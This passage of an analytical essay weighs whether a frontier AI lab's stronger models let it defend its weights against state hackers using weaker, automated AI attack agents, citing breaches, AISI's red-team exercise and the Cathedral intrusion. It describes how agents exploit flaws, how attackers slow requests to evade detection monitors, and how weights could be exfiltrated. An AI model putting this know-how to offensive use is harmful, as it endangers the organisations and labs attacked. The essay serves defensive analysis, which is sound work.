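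An unclassified network for analysing public data could easily be that kind of system. No one had published how the hackers got in when ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) covered the case, so it is not known whether this one was. If they used a known flaw, a competent hacker without AI could probably have done the same. The breach would then be evidence of poor maintenance and would support the small-margin version of the claim, in which the model adds little. It would not show that hackers with a weaker model can beat a defender who has patched everything and is watching for intrusions.

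AI may still have helped by speeding up the attacks. Officials told The New York Times that it most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. They said it was unusual for Chinese operators to succeed at so many break-ins at once. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, told the newspaper that China's security services keep long lists of targets, including well-defended agencies.

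Checking a long list of targets with a fast tool works well because even careful organisations have lapses. Suppose a target leaves a serious flaw open for one day in every 30. A team that checks by hand on one random day a month has about a 33 percent chance of catching a lapse within a year, while a tool that checks every day will catch the first one. Daily checking takes no special insight, so a cheap model may be good enough. An AI lab faces the same problem with its neglected systems, and with suppliers like ConnectWise that have access to its data.

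Getting into such a system is only the first part of stealing weights, and the FBI's findings on the later parts are mixed. In some attacks, Artex tried to reach the servers that manage a Windows network's accounts, and security software blocked it. The FBI also recorded the theft of a key that can give an attacker control of every account on a network. In other activity, Artex's agents listed which Windows machines lacked a particular security product, presumably to find easier targets. Artex can therefore get deep into some networks, but ordinary defences that don't use a frontier model have also stopped it.

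### Trading stealth for speed

By default, Artex does not try to hide its activity. Users can change details such as the address an attack comes from, but Microsoft says the most reliable sign is a large and varied burst of requests in a short time. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, told the news site Nextgov that attackers can move very fast but give up some stealth and depth to do so.

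Stealth is easier to measure than depth, because each extra request gives the defender another chance to notice the attacker. Depth is how well the attacker comes to understand one target. An agent that abandons a system after a few failures and tries the next is efficient across hundreds of organisations. It is much less useful against a single lab, where the attacker may need weeks to learn which employee can approve access to which server.

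John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, doubted early in 2026 that espionage groups would want this trade-off. In CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*, he argued that speed and scale may not help them if the operation becomes easier to detect. He expected smaller criminal groups to benefit more on average. Several state groups have adopted Artex since it came out months later, so some of them do accept a higher risk of detection. They may accept it only for early steps such as reconnaissance and password attacks, when an attacker has less to lose from being discovered than after months inside a network.

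The automated attack system exploit_agent needs less human involvement than Artex. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes what the company's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system continuously compared the code of widely used software before and after each patch. It worked out what flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it, all without a person involved. The victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

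Google identified the users of exploit_agent as Russian speakers from comments in the code, but did not attribute the tool to a state or a named group. The system combined frontier models with models running on the hackers' own machines, so its success cannot be credited to weaker models alone. It also shared Artex's drawback, as Google found that such tools leave noisy traces even when they succeed.

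Noise matters less if the attack ends before anyone responds. The FBI warns that Artex's traffic may well set off alarms, but that defenders have little time to coordinate before the attackers reach their goal. An attacker who wants a customer list can finish in an afternoon. Model weights take longer to steal because of their size. Once the attackers had broken in, copying two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the lab limited outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take almost two days, giving defenders more time to respond to alarms from the break-in.

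Stealing weights has one advantage over ordinary espionage for a noisy attacker, who no longer needs access once the weights are copied. A spy reading a ministry's email wants to keep reading it for years, so discovery at any time is a loss. In a theft of weights, noise in the last few minutes does the attacker little harm, but noise in the first few hours may prevent the theft.

### Fast offline, slow on the network

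Skilled operators may not have to accept this trade throughout an operation. Most of what exploit_agent did, from comparing patches to writing exploits, is offline work that the target cannot see. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that an open-weight model can do this work cheaply. A state team could automate that part, test the results in its own lab and give the best exploit to an experienced operator, who would use it once.

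Experts would also send better exploits to the target. After the makers of PHP, a language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. An impatient attacker who tries them all on a target reveals the attack and gains nothing, whereas a team with test machines can discard the broken ones first.

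Google's figures suggest that attackers have not lacked new flaws to exploit either. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count does not show how much of the increase is due to AI.

Work on the live network is harder to divide. An operator can slow the agents down, since anyone with Artex's source code can change how it behaves. The FBI recorded searches for hidden pages on websites that took more than 500 requests. At one request every ten minutes, 500 requests would take about three and a half days, a short time for a team with a year for its operation. Slowing down hides the burst of requests that Microsoft recommends looking for, but it doesn't hide their odd content, and a weaker model still makes more of these odd requests because it guesses wrong more often.

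The state's hackers would have to give up some of the automation. In one case, the agents listed more than 110,000 accounts, machines and other entries in a network's directory. A patient operator might look up only the few dozen that matter, which is harder to detect but requires knowing which ones they are. That knowledge comes from experience or slow study of the target, and the state's experts would spend most of their time on it.

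Some groups appear to be moving in this direction. In 2025, GTG-1002 already had people handle the steps where a mistake would be most serious. Google has also found a China-linked group building its own automated framework, probably for espionage. It is unknown whether that framework is harder to detect than Artex, and no team is publicly known to have combined fast offline work with careful manual work against a well-defended company.

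If a state team did work this way, the weaker model would do the jobs it is good at and people would do the rest, as the idea of replacement by stage predicts. The team would not have enough experts to attack hundreds of organisations at once. That would be a large loss for Storm-0940, but a very small one for a team that wants the weights of one AI lab.

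## What a stronger model gives a lab defending its weights

A state team that wants one lab's weights needs a way in that the lab has overlooked or not yet closed. Besides its head start, the lab has access that no outsider has. It can read its in-house code and settings, and it can attack a copy of its own network as often as it likes, because a failed attempt on the copy uses up only tokens.

### Searching with full access

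UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of this kind on the institute's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Staff used a separate copy of the platform with the same detection systems but no real data. They assumed an attacker already controlled an ordinary researcher's virtual machine. Several frontier models then tried to gain more privileges, steal credentials or reach other researchers' data.

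| Method | How it worked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | A commercial coding agent read the source code | The most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them exaggerated or not exploitable |
| Automated attack | An agent attacked the copy by itself | A serious flaw in how the platform kept users apart |
| Supervised attack | A security researcher approved each action and followed the best leads by hand | The same flaw |

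An ordinary user could exploit the flaw to reach other people's work without the victims having to do anything. The attack needed five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using under £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

Code review took the least preparation but the most human time, because experienced engineers had to separate real problems from false alarms. Attacking a working copy of the lab's network avoids much of that sorting, since an attack either reaches the data or doesn't. An outside attacker can't easily do the same without such a copy.

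Every model in the exercise found something worth fixing, so even a weaker model helps a defender a good deal. The most capable models also combined several flaws into a complete attack. A weaker model might have reported some of those flaws separately, and fixing one that the attack depended on would have stopped it, but the engineers would have had less reason to treat that fix as urgent.

In the same exercise, a basic commercial alerting system reported none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system noticed repeated attempts to obtain credentials and some unexpected traffic. A lab can use its best model as a practice opponent in this way and adjust its monitoring wherever the model goes undetected. A patient human operator would be less conspicuous than these agents were, so the lab would also need to have the model practise slow attacks.

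Anthropic has done such searches on a much larger scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchler (2026), in *AI thinks different*, quotes the passage and says other companies that scanned their systems with Mythos have had higher totals. Such totals don't show how many issues remain. If Anthropic had found 99 percent of them, about 180 would be left, and the danger would depend on how many of those help an attacker get in.

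### When two searches overlap

In a simple model, an attacker's chance of getting in depends heavily on the last few flaws the lab leaves unfixed. Suppose a lab's systems contain 50 flaws, each of which would let an attacker in. The lab finds and fixes each one with probability *d*, and the attacker independently finds each one with probability 0.3. The attacker can then use any given flaw with probability 0.3 × (1 − *d*), and at least one of the 50 with probability 1 − (1 − 0.3 × (1 − *d*))^50. The table gives this last probability for this attacker and for better ones.

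| What the lab does | Attacker finds 30% | Attacker finds 60% | Attacker finds everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and fixes 95% | 53% | 78% | 92% |
| Finds and fixes 99% | 14% | 26% | 39% |
| Finds 99% but fixes only half of those | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An attacker who finds every flaw has a 39 percent chance of succeeding against a lab that fixes 99 percent of its flaws, lower than the 53 percent chance a much less thorough attacker has against a lab that fixes 95 percent. If a stronger model moves a lab from 95 to 99 percent, the state's extra people and computing power can't fully make up for the difference. But the lab gains almost nothing if it finds 99 percent of its flaws and fixes only half of those.

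One flaw is rarely enough to steal weights. If an attacker must get through three separate layers of defence with 50 flaws each, the chance of getting through all three is about 15 percent when the lab fixes 95 percent of the flaws and 0.3 percent when it fixes 99 percent. A more thorough search therefore helps a lab more when its weights lie behind several layers.

The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that the attacker's and the lab's searches for flaws are independent. Suppose instead that the lab's stronger model finds every flaw the attacker's weaker model can find. The lab's security against those flaws then depends on how many it fixes in time. If it fixes them all, the attacker has no way in, but if it leaves one in ten open, an attacker who finds 30 percent of the flaws still has a 78 percent chance of finding a way in.

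Expert attackers are dangerous because they may look for flaws in places the lab has not checked. The next table compares two invented attackers facing a lab that fixes 95 percent of its flaws.

| Attacker | Share of all flaws found | Share of the lab's missed flaws found | Chance of at least one way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches much as the lab does | 50% | 5% | 12% |
| Searches in unusual places | 10% | 60% | 78% |

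The attacker who searches much as the lab does finds five times as many flaws as the other, but is far less of a threat because the lab has already fixed most of them. Average scores on hacking tests would rank the less dangerous attacker higher. A state's experts could resemble the more dangerous one if they know unpublished techniques, or if earlier break-ins taught them how companies of this kind connect their systems.

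Real searches find only some of the same flaws. Axios reports that of 18 flaws disclosed in curl in one batch, AISLE found six and Mythos Preview found one, so other people or tools must have found the remaining 11. Galea Curmi and Wilde's test also showed that different models find different flaws. These were limited searches, and a lab that repeated them for months would find more. But if repeated runs of one model keep missing the same flaws, more runs won't bring it to 99 percent.

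A lab can estimate how many flaws it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The second team found 60 percent of the first team's flaws, so its 30 are probably about 60 percent of the total, which makes the total about 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four remain. But if both teams use the same model, they will find too many of the same flaws. With 29 in common, the same calculation gives a total of about 41, which is the number already found, and the lab would wrongly conclude that nothing was left. This is a good reason to include human experts and other companies' models in the search, even weaker ones.

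### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest public test of whether developers can fix software flaws as fast as AI helps find them. It began on 7 April 2026 and gave companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic also scans open-source software and keeps a public ledger of the results.

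Few of the flaws in the ledger appear to have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a company that tracks software flaws, counted 217 marked as fixed as of 2 November. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the programs' maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). About 4 percent of all these flaws therefore had a recorded fix. In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

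The true number of fixes is higher than the ledger shows. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a later Anthropic count of 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, or about 12 percent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

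Comparing the fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws in Anthropic's count would also be unfair, because people have checked only a small part of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent. Human checking was the bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which announced a free, opt-in scanner. VulnCheck objects that the scanner shifts the checking to the maintainers. Of 34 published reports on curl, its maintainers rejected 19 as not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

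Much of this delay need not apply to a lab's own systems. A lab can order its engineers to fix its in-house code, whereas an open-source maintainer may be a volunteer with hundreds of other reports to read. It can also patch its own copy of an open-source program, or stop using it, without waiting for the maintainer. Anthropic's scans even tell it about thousands of unfixed flaws that many other companies don't know of. (A list like that would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the lab has to guard it closely as well.)

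The head start limits the time available for these fixes. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests just over four months after Mythos Preview appeared. A model that anyone could download may therefore have been able to exploit a flaw that Mythos Preview found in April and nobody had fixed by September. Other people were already finding some of the same flaws. The ledger listed two duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 in early November, which VulnCheck attributes to others finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

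Publication can shorten the deadline further. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans from January 2027 to give maintainers 30 days to work on a fix for high- and critical-severity flaws before the technical details become public. An attacker then needs only a model that can exploit the flaw, not find it. GLM-5.3 has already built Firefox exploits from published fixes for about $1,000 each. A state can therefore benefit from the stronger model's discoveries unless the lab has patched its own systems before the details are published.

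### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

A lab's own search for flaws may not reach those in other companies' software, as a break-in at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows. Cathedral, an AI security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into sensitive internal systems in less than 12 hours. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, says the agents exploited flaws in another company's business software to reach meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack chat messages.

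The two companies disagree about how serious this was. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post's account, reports that some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models. Cathedral argued in its draft report that weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had reached only limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and had not touched customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some rules of its bug-bounty programme (which lets outsiders look for flaws and report them) and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

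Anthropic also says that Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. If so, the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the effort. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the supplier had confirmed a fix.

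Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at The Washington Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he said companies in general find this difficult.

According to Anthropic, the software it could search with full access withstood attack for days, while the software it bought from a supplier did not. The model of overlapping searches predicts this result, because the lab's *d* is high for its own code and may be close to zero for a supplier's. The agents are not known to have come near the weights. But a spy could learn from such messages who works with the weights and how to approach them, and would not have reported the break-in afterwards.

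The Cathedral case doesn't show that a weaker model would have been enough, because Cathedral does not appear to have said publicly which model its agents used. It is an American company that has raised $160 million, so it may have had the best models on the market. An unnamed Trump official told The Washington Post that if such a young company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind, but that doesn't follow without knowing the model.

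The Financial Times reported on 4 December that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3 on RAND's security scale, according to a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. SL4 is the first level meant to withstand state attackers.

If the report is right, eight months with a Mythos-class model had not brought Anthropic up to the level meant for state attackers. That is compatible with 18,000 fixes, because RAND's levels also depend on things like how a lab controls its staff, buildings and hardware, which finding software flaws doesn't address. The levels describe what defences should withstand, so a lab at SL3 can't count on stopping a state team, however good its model is, though the team might still fail.

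### Two arguments about who gains more

Maschmeyer, who thinks AI is better at detection than at deception, argues that automation favours defenders more as the stakes rise. He calls this the "Automation Gap". A large organisation has more network data to analyse, so it can detect attacks better. AI lets attackers launch more attacks for the same effort, but it does little to help them succeed against a difficult target. The best teams may even do worse with AI than by hand, because models make mistakes and leave traces that defenders are more likely to recognise.

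GTG-1002 is one of Maschmeyer's examples. The group relied almost entirely on well-known tools that good defenders can recognise, and it failed against most of its targets. Maschmeyer concludes that it would most likely have failed if it had been targeting one particular high-value organisation. An attacker who wants a particular lab's weights also has to breach one specific organisation.

His theory requires that both sides adopt AI, defenders patch flaws promptly, and the limits of current models persist. The ledger shows how slow patching can be for open-source software. The third condition was already in doubt when his article appeared on 8 April, the day after Glasswing began. He wrote that models struggle to generate original exploits, but Mythos Preview could already do so. The Russian group GTG-20006 also had agents rework its malware to evade detection.

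The argument is stronger for live networks, where thousands of failed sign-ins exposed Artex users. Even there, it applies only to attackers who automate the deceptive parts of the work, and a state team can have people do those parts instead.

Withers's report *Tipping the Scales* accepts that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but warns that the cost of running the best models might change this. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, whereas the most capable AI costs money every time it runs. The search that found Mythos Preview's OpenBSD flaw cost just under $20,000, so a lab that ran a similar search on 1,000 programs would pay about $20 million. An attacker with $1 million could pick ten of those programs and spend $100,000 on each, five times as much per program as the lab. Withers adds that the flaws in complex software are practically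 inexhaustible, so the attacker's deeper search would probably find some that the lab missed.

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, according to the same report. This makes broad searches cheaper for a lab willing to use last year's level of ability, but also for an attacker limited to that level.

A frontier lab is probably limited more by skilled engineers than by the cost of tokens. AISI spent less than £1,000 searching its platform for flaws, and at that rate searching 1,000 similar platforms would cost under £1 million. Experienced engineers are harder to add, and they have to assess every plausible report and fix every real flaw without breaking the system, while the attacker can stop at the first flaw that works. The report's economic argument therefore still applies, with skilled people as the scarce resource instead of computing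 power. A better model reduces their work if it raises fewer false alarms or writes reliable fixes itself.

The two arguments concern different parts of a theft. The resources needed to search affect whether attackers find a way in, and the difficulty of deception affects whether they can reach the weights and copy them unnoticed. A lab that fails to keep attackers out could still keep its weights if it defends well inside its own network.

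### Ways around the model gap

An employee who is allowed to copy the weights can steal them without exploiting a software flaw. Tangermann also mentions an OpenAI engineer whom US authorities arrested in October, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The case had nothing to do with any AI model's hacking ability. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

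A strong model gives some protection against insiders and stolen passwords. AISI started its exercise with the access that a bribed researcher or a stolen login would provide, and found that it reached much further than anyone intended. Closing such gaps limits what an attacker can do with one account, but it doesn't help when the account belongs to somebody whose job includes handling the weights.

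The lab can reduce the number of people able to copy the weights. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help a foreign state. If 2,000 employees can copy the weights, the chance that at least one of them would help is 86 percent. If only 50 can, the chance is about 5 percent. If any copy also needs approval from two of those 50, the state needs two willing helpers, and the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has introduced restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, which may limit access in this way.

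Suppliers' software is harder to secure, because the lab usually can't read the code or control how quickly the supplier fixes it. Storm-0940 tried to reach ConnectWise's customers through ConnectWise's software, and Cathedral also came in through a supplier's product. The lab's safest course is to assume that such software will fail and to keep it disconnected from the machines that hold the weights.

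The lab can also remove software it doesn't need. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake calling this "the one thing that reliably works". In the model of overlapping searches, if the lab fixes 95 percent of flaws, cutting their number from 50 to five reduces the attacker's chance from 53 to 7 percent. Keeping all 50 and fixing 99 percent reduces it only to 14 percent. A good model can help with this work too. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, reports that Claude's findings in 25 projects included protections that had been off without anyone noticing.

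Isolation makes every later step harder, even for a very capable attacker. *Tipping the Scales* cites Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility with no internet connection. Its makers needed years of intelligence on the equipment inside and had to program the attack in advance because they could hardly communicate with the malware once it was there. Withers warns that an adaptable AI agent could make such operations easier, since it could make decisions inside the network without sending the messages that often give intruders away. A state could use an open-weight model for this, but one the size of GLM-5.3 takes up about 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which is difficult to smuggle in and run unnoticed. The agent would probably have to be much smaller, so the model gap would be wider than official tests suggest.

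Stuxnet only had to cause damage, whereas a thief has to get the weights out. If the lab physically limits the outgoing connection to one gigabyte a day, sending out two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days, or more than five years, and by then the model would be long out of date. Finding more software flaws doesn't help the attacker if no software can lift the limit.

Such a strict limit is difficult for a model that serves the public. A token of English text is about four bytes, so a service that writes 500 billion tokens a day sends out about two terabytes. A thief could hide a copy of the weights in that traffic if the lab monitored only the total. The lab would have to limit each server separately or check that outgoing data is an answer to a user. For an unreleased model that only a few hundred researchers use, one gigabyte a day, or about 250 million tokens, may be enough if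 the heavy automated work stays inside the cluster.
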